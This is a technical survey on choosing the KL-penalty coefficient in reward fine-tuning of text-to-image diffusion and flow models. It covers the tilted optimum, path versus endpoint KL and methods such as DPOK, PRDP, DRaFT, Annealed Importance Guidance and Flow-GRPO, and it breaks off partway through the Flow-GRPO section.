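# Choosing the KL coefficient and tracing reward–divergence frontiers for image generators

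## What the KL penalty and its coefficient do

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images. Many then train it further to raise a numerical score, or reward, such as the share of pictures that contain the right number of objects. This second stage is called reward fine-tuning. Without a restraint, the score can keep rising while the pictures get worse or start to look alike. A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a fixed reference model, usually the generator before reward fine-tuning. The penalty is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The KL coefficient β sets the penalty's weight relative to the reward.

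### From noise to image

Most current generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on reinforcement learning for image models, describes a diffusion model as a chain of random draws that begins at pure noise, x_T. At each step, the network computes a mean from the current noisy image x_t and the prompt. The sampler then draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) centred on that mean, with a spread σ_t set by a fixed schedule. After T steps, the result is the finished image x_0.

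Flow-matching models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, work slightly differently, as *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) describes. Training mixes a real image x_0 with noise x_1 to get x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + t·x_1, and the network learns to predict the velocity x_1 − x_0. To generate an image, the sampler starts from random noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocity back to t = 0, with no further randomness. Reinforcement learning needs random variation because it compares outcomes, so *Flow-GRPO* adds fresh noise at every step and adjusts the rest of the update to keep the distribution of images at each t the same. Each step is then a Gaussian draw, as in a diffusion model. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal et al., 2024) writes both families as one stochastic differential equation, so the same KL penalty applies to both.

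### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Fine-tuning needs a score that a computer can calculate for each image. Liu and colleagues train on three kinds. The first comes from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check counts, colours and positions. For counts, the reward is 1 − |number found − number requested| / number requested, so an image with three dogs scores 0.75 if the prompt specifies four. The second is for prompts that specify the words on a sign, and it falls with each wrong letter. The third is PickScore, a neural network trained on human choices between pairs of images.

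Each of these is a proxy reward that stands in for what people want from a picture but covers only part of it. The sign reward, for example, has no term for lighting or anatomy. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the vulnerability of image rewards to this partial coverage. Reward hacking is a rise in the proxy reward while image quality, diversity or fidelity to the prompt falls. Under the formal definition in *GARDO* (2025), a proxy is hackable relative to a reference model if some model that maximises the proxy does worse than the reference model on the true reward. In the paper's opening example, plain reinforcement learning on the sign-reading score raises that score and lowers image quality.

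Nobody can compute the true reward, so developers watch held-out metrics, which are scores that training does not optimise. Liu and colleagues compute four on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts, covering aesthetics, technical quality and human preference. Whether a metric is held out depends on the experiment. One of the four is ImageReward, a model of human preference, which Fan and colleagues had used as their training reward. A held-out metric is itself a proxy, so a steady value can rule out only the kind of damage it measures.

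### The objective and its optimum

For two distributions p and q over images, KL(p ‖ q) is the average of ln(p(x)/q(x)) over images x drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats. If a fine-tuned model draws only from one fifth of the reference model's output, in unchanged proportions, each image it makes is five times as likely as before, so its divergence from the reference model is ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats.

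The order of the two distributions in the KL matters. Images that the fine-tuned model generates often but the reference model almost never generates add large terms to the average, while images that the fine-tuned model has stopped generating add nothing directly. A model that kept only one thousandth of the reference model's probability mass, in the same relative proportions, would have a KL of ln 1000 = 6.9 nats, so a large loss of variety can look small on this scale.

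The objective subtracts the penalty from the expected reward:

J(p) = E_p[r(x)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here p is the distribution of finished images for one prompt, p_ref is the reference model's distribution, r is the proxy reward, and E_p is the average over images drawn from p. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, call this the most common formulation of the problem.

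The best p has a closed form. Let Z be the average of exp(r(x)/β) over images drawn from the reference model, and define

p*(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

This is the tilted distribution: the reference distribution with extra weight on images of high reward. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x) = β ln(p*(x)/p_ref(x)) + β ln Z. Put that into J(p), and the terms in p_ref cancel, which leaves

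J(p) = β ln Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*).

The first term does not depend on p, and the second is at most zero, reaching zero only when p equals p*. So the tilted distribution is the unique optimum, and the objective's maximum is β ln Z. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) makes this argument for diffusion models with β set to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that the argument needs no calculus, only the fact that a KL divergence cannot be negative. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, with β as the temperature, and Dymetman traces its later rediscovery in control theory, reinforcement learning and the fine-tuning of language models.

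As β grows, the tilted distribution returns to the reference model. As β shrinks towards zero, it concentrates on the highest-reward images that the reference model can produce. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) states this second limit with κ in place of β, and other papers write λ, α, γ or η. A few use β for the inverse of the quantity it denotes here. In *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, a large β pushes hard towards high reward and risks reward hacking.

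The formula also limits how much more likely any single image can become. For a reward between 0 and 1, exp(r/β) is at most exp(1/β), and Z is at least 1. As Bhatnagar (2026) notes in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, no image can therefore become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model, and an image that the reference model could never make stays impossible. The limit is 2.7 times at β = 1, 55 times at β = 0.25, and about 10⁴³ times at β = 0.01, which is effectively no limit.

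The reward and the coefficient enter the formula only as the ratio r/β, so if every reward is multiplied by ten, β must also rise tenfold to give the same optimum. Fan and colleagues weight the reward and the penalty separately, but only the ratio of the two weights affects the optimum. Liu and colleagues divide each reward by the spread of rewards among images for the same prompt, so their coefficient applies to a rescaled score. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of its reward.

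### A pass/fail reward, worked through

Take one prompt and a reward of 1 for a correct image and 0 for an incorrect one. Suppose that 20% of the reference model's images are correct. In the tilted distribution the correct images have total weight 0.2 × exp(1/β) and the incorrect ones 0.8, so that

Z = 0.8 + 0.2 × exp(1/β) and pass rate = 0.2 × exp(1/β) / Z.

Each correct image becomes exp(1/β)/Z times as likely as before, and each incorrect one becomes 1/Z times as likely. Averaging the logarithms of these factors gives KL = (pass rate)/β − ln Z.

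| β | exp(1/β) | Z | Pass rate | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.718 | 1.344 | 0.544 / 1.344 = 0.40 | 0.4046 − 0.2954 = 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 7.389 | 2.278 | 1.478 / 2.278 = 0.65 | 1.2976 − 0.8232 = 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 54.60 | 11.72 | 10.92 / 11.72 = 0.93 | 3.7270 − 2.4613 = 1.27 |

The pass rates are quicker to compute from odds. The reference model's odds of a correct image are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, and the tilt multiplies them by exp(1/β). Bhatnagar states the same rule in log-odds, which rise by 1/β on every prompt. The change in pass rate still differs between prompts. At β = 0.25, a prompt on which the reference model succeeds 1% of the time reaches a pass rate of only 36%, at a divergence of 0.99 nats.

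Rejection sampling, the standard method for sampling from the tilted distribution, requires no training. As Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) describe in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, it draws an image from the reference model and keeps it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. In the example, this keeps every correct image and, at β = 0.25, keeps an incorrect one with probability exp(−4), or 1.8%. Each image kept takes 4.7 draws on average, or 36 for the prompt with a 1% pass rate. Tang, in *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control*, describes the aim of fine-tuning as reaching the same distribution in a single pass.

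### The curve and the frontier

Plotted against divergence, the pass rate starts at 0.20 at 0 nats, which is the reference model itself. It rises to 0.40 at 0.11 nats, 0.65 at 0.47 nats and 0.93 at 1.27 nats, and the curve flattens as it rises. The pass rate reaches 1 at ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats, where the model draws only correct images, in the same relative proportions as the reference model. The first 0.11 nats raise the pass rate by 0.20, while the last 0.34 nats raise it by only 0.07. Divergence beyond 1.61 nats cannot raise it further.

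A plot of this kind, with one point for each coefficient or each saved checkpoint of a method, is a reward–divergence curve. The frontier is the highest reward attainable at each level of divergence. For the endpoint distributions considered so far, the tilted distributions are the frontier. A distribution with the same divergence as p* and a higher average reward would score higher than p* on J, which is impossible because p* maximizes J. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) proves in general that the tilted distributions are the frontier. The slope of the frontier at the point for β is β. At β = 0.5, a little extra divergence raises the reward by half as much, and moving further along the curve would increase the penalty by more than the reward.

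Close to the reference model, the gain grows roughly as the square root of the divergence, so doubling a small gain takes about four times the divergence. For the pass/fail example, the leading term in Choi and colleagues' formula is 0.57 × √KL. At 0.11 nats, this gives a gain of 0.19, compared with the exact value of 0.20.

Choi and colleagues instead study how the quality people perceive changes as a proxy improves. Along the tilted path, the change follows A√KL + B·KL for small divergences. The coefficient A reflects how well proxy and human ratings agree, and when A is positive, a negative B means that the gain has begun to saturate. Their data are mostly ratings of text, such as summaries and translations, but the algebra also applies to images. With a pass/fail reward, the tilt multiplies the probability of every correct image by the same factor, so the mix of good and bad pictures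 among them doesn't change. Suppose the correct images average 5.0 on some held-out quality score and the incorrect ones 5.5 (invented figures). As the pass rate rises from 0.20 to 0.93, average quality falls from 5.40 to 5.03, and it can never fall below 5.0. A larger drop would mean that training had left the tilted path.

Trained models can fall below the frontier. When Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on preference data with three random seeds, the realised gain was about half of what the ideal tilt gives at the same divergence. One small experiment doesn't establish how large the shortfall is for image generators. For any of them, though, a curve traced from trained models can lie on or below the frontier, but not above it.

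### What image models penalise in practice

The divergence in the formulas above is the endpoint KL, between two distributions of finished images. For diffusion and flow models, nobody can compute it directly because it requires the probability of a finished image. Fan and colleagues point out that this probability is an integral over all the denoising paths that lead to the image, with no known closed form. Language models don't have this problem, as Anil and colleagues observe, because the probability of a text is easy to calculate.

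A single step is tractable. Starting from the same noisy image x_t, the fine-tuned model and the reference model each define a Gaussian for the next image, with the same spread σ_t and with different means μ_θ and μ_ref. Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024), in *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, work out the divergence between the two, the per-step KL, which comes to

per-step KL = ‖μ_θ(x_t) − μ_ref(x_t)‖² / (2σ_t²).

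For a flow model, Liu and colleagues rewrite this as a weight times the squared difference between the two predicted velocities. The weight depends on how much noise the sampler adds, so the same pair of networks can give different values under different samplers.

The path KL adds the per-step terms along a sampling run and averages over runs of the fine-tuned model:

path KL = E[ Σ_t per-step KL at x_t ].

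Han and colleagues show that this sum equals the divergence between the two distributions of whole paths, from starting noise to finished image. Fan and colleagues prove that it is at least as large as the endpoint KL and use it in their training objective as a computable substitute. Each path includes its finished image, so any difference between two models' image distributions is also a difference between their path distributions. Two models can also take different paths to the same distribution of images, so Passaro and colleagues object that the substitute penalises changes in the sampling process even when the output has not changed.

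The path KL can be much larger than the endpoint KL. Suppose an image consists of 10,000 numbers and fine-tuning shifts each predicted mean by 1% of σ_t. The per-step KL is 10,000 × 0.01² / 2 = 0.5 nats, so ten such steps give a path KL of 5 nats. That is about three times the 1.61 nats at which the pass/fail example reaches a perfect score. Some methods use a penalty even less directly tied to the endpoint KL, called a velocity anchor, which penalizes the squared velocity difference at freshly noised images. This squared difference would equal the path KL if it were weighted correctly over time and computed on paths drawn from the model itself, but Passaro and colleagues note that the weightings in use are heuristic.

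Replacing the endpoint KL with a path KL also shifts the optimum. In the usual setup, the fine-tuned model must start from the same noise distribution as the reference model. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that the optimum is then no longer the tilted distribution, because the images from each starting noise are tilted separately. Suppose that half of the starting noises lead to a correct image 40% of the time and the other half never do, which again makes 20% overall. At β = 0.25 the first half rises to 97% and the second stays at zero, so the overall pass rate is 49%, compared with 93% under the tilted distribution. If the sampler adds no noise after the start, the starting noise determines the image, and fine-tuning under this penalty has no effect. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove the bias with a noise schedule that makes the finished image independent of the starting noise. Tang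 restores the tilted distribution by optimising the distribution of the starting noise as well.

Bhatnagar checked how closely a real model follows the tilt, using the public checkpoint that Liu and colleagues trained on GenEval with a small KL penalty. On 398 new prompts, the single shift in log-odds that best fit the change from the reference model to the fine-tuned one was 1.80. This multiplies the odds of a correct image by 6.1, which would raise a prompt's accuracy from 20% to 60%. However, the shift varied strongly between prompts and was larger where the reference model was weak. A common shift predicted 61.5% accuracy, but the checkpoint reached 68.0%. Bhatnagar gives three reasons to expect a mismatch: the penalty applies at each denoising step, the training reward is graded while the example's is only 0 or 1, and training stops before the optimum. The tilted distribution is still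 a useful reference, but it can't be used to calculate the β that a given model needs.

Three practical questions remain. How do developers choose the coefficient for a particular model and reward? Does changing it during training help? What makes two reward–divergence curves comparable when one sampler adds more noise than another?

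## First penalties on Stable Diffusion, and the first reward–diversity curves

Between 2023 and early 2025, researchers developed the first workable penalties for image generators and ran the first sweeps over the penalty coefficient, mostly on versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released diffusion models. Newer models have since replaced these, and the coefficients found then don't carry over, but some of the problems from that time are still open.

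### DPOK: a penalty inside the policy gradient

In DPOK, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise its ImageReward score. They used LoRA, a technique that freezes the network's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Training alternates between drawing images from the current model and updating the model on them. With α as the weight on the reward and KL_t as the per-step KL at x_t, the update follows

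E[ α · r(x_0) · Σ_t ∇ ln p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) − β · Σ_t ∇ KL_t(x_t) ].

The first half is an ordinary policy gradient, which makes all the random draws that led to a high-scoring image more likely, whether or not each one helped the score. The second half needs no trial and error, because the per-step KL has a formula that the computer can differentiate directly. This half pulls the model's predicted mean back towards the reference model's at every noisy image along the way.

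This only approximates the gradient of reward minus path KL. Changing an early step also changes the noisy images that later steps start from, which can raise the penalty at those steps. The exact gradient therefore has an extra term that penalizes each step for the divergence at later steps. Fan and colleagues dropped this term to save computation, so their version penalizes each step only for its own divergence from the reference model. They report that training works well without the term.

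The single-prompt runs use α = 10 and β = 0.01. The ratio β/α = 0.001 is the β of the objective J, so one extra point of ImageReward offsets 1,000 nats of path KL. This coefficient is small, but path KLs for images are large. Consider again an image of 10,000 numbers. If fine-tuning shifts every predicted mean by 5% of σ_t, each step adds 12.5 nats and fifty steps add 625, for a penalty of about 0.6 points of ImageReward. The paper's gains are of the same order, so the penalty can affect training.

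The multi-prompt runs used a smaller β of 0.001, larger batches, a learned estimate of the expected reward and longer training, with 50,000 generated images instead of the 20,000 in the single-prompt runs. ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on 104 MS-CoCo captions and from 0.13 to 0.58 on 183 DrawBench prompts. An aesthetic score that training did not use barely changed, moving from 5.39 to 5.43 on the MS-CoCo captions and from 5.31 to 5.35 on the DrawBench prompts. The paper reports no run without a penalty on these prompts, so its results don't show whether β kept the aesthetic score steady.

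The direct test of the penalty compared models with and without it on one prompt, "A green colored rabbit", using 50 images from each. The model with the penalty scored well on both ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, while some images from the model without it had over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. This is evidence that some penalty helps, but two settings on one prompt cannot show how strong it should be. Fan and colleagues list the values they tried for several hyperparameters of their supervised baseline, but they give only the final values of the penalty coefficient β.

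### Two penalties for supervised fine-tuning

The paper's real sweep of the penalty weight is for the supervised baseline. Supervised fine-tuning draws 20,000 images from the reference model once, scores them, and trains the model to reproduce them from noised copies, with each image's error weighted by its reward. Fan and colleagues tried penalty weights γ of 0.1, 1, 2 and 5 with two forms of penalty. Both start from the KL in the opposite direction, KL(p_ref ‖ p_θ), which grows large when the fine-tuned model stops making images that the reference model makes.

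KL-D works through the data. It adds γ to every reward, so the loss for an image becomes

(r + γ) · ‖x_0 − f_θ(x_t)‖² / (2σ_t²),

where f_θ(x_t) is the network's prediction of the finished image. The addition flattens the weights. Take two images with rewards of 0.5 and 1.5. Without a penalty the better one counts three times as much. At γ = 1 it counts 1.67 times as much, and at γ = 5 only 1.18 times, so the model goes back to imitating the reference model's average output. ImageReward can be negative, and Fan and colleagues set any negative r + γ to zero, because training sometimes failed otherwise.

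KL-O works through the output. It leaves the rewards alone and adds a separate term for the difference between the two networks' predictions:

[ r · ‖x_0 − f_θ(x_t)‖² + γ · ‖f_ref(x_t) − f_θ(x_t)‖² ] / (2σ_t²).

This is a close relative of the velocity anchor.

On the green rabbit prompt, KL-D raised the aesthetic score slightly, did little for visual quality even at large γ, and tended to lower ImageReward. KL-O corrected the over-saturated images when γ was large, but ImageReward then dropped significantly. None of the supervised settings did well on both scores, whereas the reinforcement-learning model with its single β did. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the images on which the penalty is measured. Supervised training uses a fixed set, while reinforcement learning draws new samples at each update, so the penalty reflects the model as it changes. They used KL-O with γ = 2 for their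 main comparison. These results again come from one prompt and 50 images per model, but they are an early example of the trade-off between reward and image quality involved in every later choice of coefficient.

### PRDP: a coefficient of 10, and one of 0.00003

Policy gradients turned out to be unstable on large sets of prompts. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, replaced them with a regression that has the same optimum on paper. At the optimum of reward minus β times path KL, the log of how much likelier a sampling run has become is r/β − ln Z. The constant Z is unknown, but it is the same for every run on one prompt, so it cancels between two runs a and b:

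ln(p_θ(a)/p_ref(a)) − ln(p_θ(b)/p_ref(b)) = (r_a − r_b)/β.

The method draws several images for a prompt, computes the left side from the denoising steps, and trains the model to match the right side. A limit on how far each update can move the log ratios keeps training stable. The coefficient has become the divisor in a regression target. (A model that must keep the reference model's starting noise generally can't satisfy the equation exactly, for the reason that Domingo-Enrich and colleagues gave.)

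Deng and colleagues tested the penalty with a reward that is easy to exploit, the LAION aesthetic predictor, which scores how attractive an image looks without using the prompt. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal, for 250 epochs of 512 scored images. They compared their method with DDPO, a policy-gradient method without a KL penalty that Black and colleagues developed at the same time as DPOK. The held-out metrics, which both use the prompt, were PickScore and HPSv2, another network trained on human choices between images.

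DDPO ended up drawing similar pictures regardless of the animal named in the prompt. PRDP with β = 0.1 did the same, with a higher aesthetic score than DDPO. As β rose, the held-out scores recovered, and at β = 10 the model clearly improved on Stable Diffusion's aesthetic score without losing fidelity to the prompt. DDPO had run for the full 250 epochs, and an earlier checkpoint might have looked better, which bears on whether a penalty does more than slow training down.

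The comparison between β = 0.1 and β = 10 is the more useful one because only the coefficient changes. The published code averages the log ratios over the 50 denoising steps, while the derivation sums them, so a stated β of 10 acts like 0.2 on the path KL. At that value, if one sampling run's image scores one aesthetic point higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's should rise by 5 nats, or a factor of about 150. At a stated β of 0.1, the increase is 500 nats, so the penalty is no restraint in practice.

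In their other runs, Deng and colleagues used far smaller coefficients, 3 × 10⁻⁵ for training on 45 prompts with HPSv2 or PickScore and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for training on more than 100,000 prompts. Part of the gap comes from the scale of the rewards, since HPSv2 rose only from 0.2855 to 0.3471 in the small run, while aesthetic scores can move by whole points. But scale can't explain a factor of 300,000. By the same arithmetic, the gain of 0.06 corresponds to a target of roughly 100,000 nats, which no usable model will reach. In those runs, the limit on each update and the length of training probably restrained the model, with almost no contribution from the KL weight. A β listed in a settings table is therefore weak evidence that the penalty had an effect.

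### A sweep on two models and two rewards

Neither paper measured how much diversity is lost for each extra unit of reward. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) were the first to do so systematically, in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, which appeared at a computer-vision conference in early 2025. They began by proving that reward alone is a bad objective, because the distribution with the highest expected reward puts all its mass on the single best-scoring image. Better rewards don't change this. Neither does randomly switching off parts of the reward network during training, because averaging over the random choices gives another reward function. The proof assumes a model that can represent any distribution, which real networks can't. Still, Jena and colleagues saw severe loss of variety even with LoRA, which allows only small changes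 to the model. A later paper, *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), treats this collapse as a basic limitation of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

Their training method was DRaFT, which does without policy gradients. PickScore and HPSv2 are neural networks, so the computer can differentiate the score with respect to the image and pass the gradient back into the generator. In the version that Jena and colleagues used, the gradient passes back through the last denoising step only. Their penalty, with weight λ, is

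λ · Σ_t ‖ε_θ(x_t) − ε_ref(x_t)‖²,

where ε is each network's prediction of the noise in x_t. It stands in for the path KL but leaves out the weighting by σ_t.

They trained two models, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), on each of the two rewards, with λ at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. They used 50,000 training prompts from Pick-a-Pic, the collection of user-written prompts used to train PickScore. Each run took four hours on eight H100 GPUs, so one point on a curve took 32 GPU-hours, an eight-point curve took 256, and the whole sweep took about 1,000.

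To draw a curve they needed two numbers for each model. The vertical axis is the training reward, averaged over images for prompts that people commonly use as tests: more than 1,600 from PartiPrompts, and 800 in each of four styles (photos, anime, concept art and paintings) from the HPSv2 benchmark. The horizontal axis is diversity. For this they picked 40 complex PartiPrompts by hand, generated 50 images for each with the same random seeds for every model, and compared the images with the reference model's on several measures, all computed from the 2,048 features of a standard image-recognition network:

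- Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the mean and the covariance of the features, so it rises if the images move or if their spread changes.
- Recall is roughly the share of the reference model's images that lie within the region the fine-tuned model's images cover.
- Spectral distance compares only the eigenvalues of the two covariance matrices, which measure how widely the images spread in each direction. A shift of the mean or a rotation leaves it at zero. A second version compares the logarithms of the eigenvalues.

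In every plot, the reference model is at one end, with a recall of 1 and a distance of 0, and the unpenalised DRaFT model is at the other, with the highest reward. Each value of λ adds a point between them. A hypothetical ideal model, with DRaFT's reward and the reference model's diversity, marks the corner where a curve would ideally reach. Each point's reward and diversity are measured on different prompts, and the 40 hand-picked prompts used for diversity are weak evidence for the point's horizontal position. The paper plots the points without tabulating them, so it compares curves by which one lies higher.

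The plots include a second set of points, made by LoRA scaling, which takes almost no extra computation. LoRA scaling multiplies the added weights by a factor between 0 and 1 after training, where 0 gives back the reference model and 1 gives the fully fine-tuned one. Jena and colleagues show that, if the loss is roughly bowl-shaped around its minimum, this scaling is equivalent to training with a penalty on the change in weights. A factor of 0.5 corresponds to weighting the penalty and the loss equally.

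### Three complaints about the penalty

Jena and colleagues' first complaint is that searching for a good λ is inefficient, because a developer has to fix it before training and can't tell whether it was a good choice until the run has finished.

They also found that a λ that works well for one model may not work for another. On SDXL, λ = 10 gave high-quality images, judged by eye. Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at such values and did best at 0.1. Since 0.1 is the smallest value in the sweep, the best setting for that model may be lower still. Image size doesn't explain the difference. SDXL's images have four times as many pixels, and the penalty as written sums over all of them, so the same λ should weigh more heavily on SDXL.

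The breakdown at large λ is strange, because a stronger penalty should bring the optimum closer to the reference model, which makes good pictures. A model that breaks down there has not found the optimum of its objective, so the problem is in the training. The learning rate may be the cause, since it was the same for all runs regardless of the penalty, but the paper doesn't test this. Part of the difference between the two models may therefore come from how strong a penalty each could be trained with, rather than how much divergence each one needed.

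The last complaint is that the penalty can work against what people want. Jena and colleagues call this "reference mismatch", a term from earlier work on preference training. It occurs when the preferred images have features that the reference model's images lack. In DPOK, for example, Stable Diffusion tended to draw whiskey for the prompt "Four roses", because a whiskey brand has that name. Fine-tuning on ImageReward raised the score from −0.52 to 1.12 and produced flowers. This required moving away from the reference model, so a strong enough penalty would have kept the whiskey. The same problem is inherent in the tilted distribution, as the earlier example of a prompt with a 1% pass rate showed.

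Jena and colleagues link this to timing, since a diffusion model's early steps determine the composition and its late steps fill in detail. They illustrate the difference with a toy distribution with two narrow peaks, at −1 and 1. Sampling that restarts from a very noisy point reaches both peaks, while sampling that restarts from a slightly noisy point reaches only the nearest one. If variety is decided early and style late, a penalty of equal strength throughout also limits changes in style, which the reward is meant to produce.

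That argument is plausible, but the experiment tests it less directly than it seems. According to the paper, the gradients of both the reward and the penalty pass through only the last few denoising steps, and all experiments used a single step. If this holds for the penalised runs too, the penalty acted directly only on the last step, where Jena and colleagues want it weakest, and reached the early steps only through the weights that all steps share. DPOK's penalty covers every step of the chain, so a poor curve for the DRaFT penalty is little evidence of how DPOK's would have performed.

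### Annealed Importance Guidance

Their alternative, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), has no penalty in training. It takes a DRaFT model that has been pushed as far as the reward will take it and restores variety while generating images. The procedure needs both networks:

1. Start from random noise, as usual.
2. At each denoising step, run the reference model and the fine-tuned model on the same noisy image and the same prompt.
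3. Average their two predictions, with weight w(t) on the reference model and 1 − w(t) on the fine-tuned one.
4. Take the step with the averaged prediction, and lower w for the next.

The paper writes the weight as γ(t), which has nothing to do with the γ of supervised fine-tuning. It starts at 1 at pure noise (t = T) and reaches 0 at the finished image (t = 0). In between it follows

w(t) = 1 − ((T − t)/T)^p,

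where p sets how long the reference model stays in charge.

| Noise remaining (t/T) | w at p = 1 | w at p = 2 | w at p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reference model therefore determines the composition, and the fine-tuned model finishes the picture with no pull back towards the reference. The name comes from annealed importance sampling, a statistical method that moves from an easy distribution to a hard one through a series of blends, each the product of powers of the two. The networks predict gradients of log-probabilities, so multiplying the distributions amounts to averaging the predictions. This justifies AIG only by analogy. It doesn't imply that AIG samples from the tilted distribution, and AIG has no β to specify which tilted distribution that would be.

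The parameter p is convenient because it is a setting of the sampler and can be changed without retraining. Jena and colleagues drew AIG's curve by generating images from one trained model at seven values of p between 1 and 5, whereas the penalty's curve took eight training runs. However, AIG requires the user to run two networks at every step. *ImageReFL* (2025) includes a similar scheme that switches between models instead of blending them gradually, using the reference model for the early steps and the reward-tuned model for the later ones.

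On models trained with PickScore, AIG's curve lay above those of the KL penalty and LoRA scaling on every diversity measure, for both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL. LoRA scaling came close on FID but had low recall and a larger spectral distance, especially on SDXL. On models trained with HPSv2, AIG still led for both base models, but by less. LoRA scaling tended to beat the KL penalty with PickScore but seemed to lose to it with HPSv2, so the ranking of these two older methods is not stable even between two similar preference scores.

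The held-out CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its caption. The unpenalised DRaFT models scored lower on it than the reference model throughout, so the rise in reward came with some loss of fidelity to the prompt. Changing the strength of any of the three methods moved the CLIP score very little. AIG scored higher than LoRA scaling overall but lower on photo prompts, because reward training makes pictures more cartoonish and AIG keeps more of that look.

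Jena and colleagues also asked 36 people to compare sets of nine images side by side and collected more than 1,500 votes. AIG won clearly on diversity and did better on quality, with no loss of fidelity to the prompt. However, the study compared AIG only with the DRaFT model trained without regularisation, which is the easiest to beat on diversity, and not with a model trained at a well-chosen λ.

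AIG also assumes, as Jena and colleagues state, that every composition the reference model might produce has a high-reward version nearby. This is usually true for style, which is mostly what PickScore and HPSv2 change, but often false for counts and positions. If the composition already has three dogs when the fine-tuned model takes over, refining the image won't add a fourth. Jena and colleagues report a large gain in quality but no significant gain in fidelity to the prompt, so AIG looks poorly suited to a proxy reward like GenEval accuracy.

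### What a diversity axis changes

Jena and colleagues plot reward against KL only for the penalised runs. Their curves comparing AIG, LoRA scaling and the penalty have diversity on the horizontal axis, which affects the conclusions we can draw from the comparison.

Suppose an image feature, such as brightness, has mean 0 and variance 4 under the reference model. One fine-tuned model makes all its images brighter without changing the variance. Another keeps the mean but halves the standard deviation, from 2 to 1.

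| Model | Mean | Variance | FID | Spectral distance | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter, equally varied | 3 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 1.13 |
| Same average, less varied | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.32 |

FID and KL both place the less varied model closer to the reference, while spectral distance places the brighter one closer. Jena and colleagues designed spectral distance to ignore reference mismatch and measure only lost spread. A KL penalty applies to both kinds of change, and in this example it is larger for the harmless change in brightness. When reward is plotted against spectral distance, a KL-penalised model therefore gives up reward to limit a change that the distance ignores.

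The optimality result also doesn't apply on a diversity axis, because the tilted distributions are the frontier only when the horizontal axis is endpoint KL. A method can therefore beat even a perfectly trained KL penalty on a diversity axis. AIG's curves show more variety at a given reward, but a plot of reward against KL could rank the methods differently.

Diversity has one large advantage as an axis, which is that it can be measured from finished images alone. AIG changes the sampler after training, and LoRA scaling changes the weights. Jena and colleagues describe AIG with a sampler that adds no noise after the start. With σ_t at zero, the per-step KL is infinite unless the two models agree exactly. Endpoint measures such as FID and recall still work, so they offer one way to put very different methods on a common scale.

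But they treat the reference model's variety as the ideal, and sometimes it isn't. In the pass/fail example, four-fifths of the reference model's images are wrong, so a model that draws only correct ones has to give up most of the reference model's range, and its recall would fall. The problem is milder with PickScore and HPSv2, because a change of style can leave the range of compositions unchanged. When a reward marks some images as incorrect, part of the measured loss of diversity can be the improvement that training was meant to produce.

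## Flow-GRPO: one fixed coefficient for each task

Jena and colleagues complained that developers have to choose the penalty's weight blind. Flow-GRPO (Liu et al., 2025) partly addresses this with a tuning rule based on the divergence, which developers can monitor during training. The rule gave one fixed β for each of three rewards. Many later methods for flow models build on Flow-GRPO, and their developers have kept its penalty, changed the coefficient by large factors or dropped the penalty.

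### The objective

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimisation, a method first used on language models. It judges each output against others made for the same prompt. One round of Flow-GRPO training works like this:

1. The current model draws 24 images for a prompt, adding fresh noise at each step, and the program stores the noisy images along the way.
2. The reward scores each finished image, giving R_i for image i.
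3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. The result is the advantage, A_i = (R_i − mean) / std.
4. The optimiser makes the denoising steps behind high-advantage images more likely and those behind low-advantage images less likely.

For one stored step of one image, let ρ be the probability of that draw under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that made the images. The objective is the average, over the 24 images and all the steps, of

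min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) − β · KL_t.

The clip function holds ρ within a narrow range around 1. If an image has a positive advantage and the update has already made one of its steps 1 + ε times as likely, raising ρ further does not increase the objective. This keeps a single batch from moving the model far from its recent version, but many small updates can still take it any distance from the reference model. KL_t, the per-step KL from the reference model, is not clipped, and penalizing it limits that total distance.

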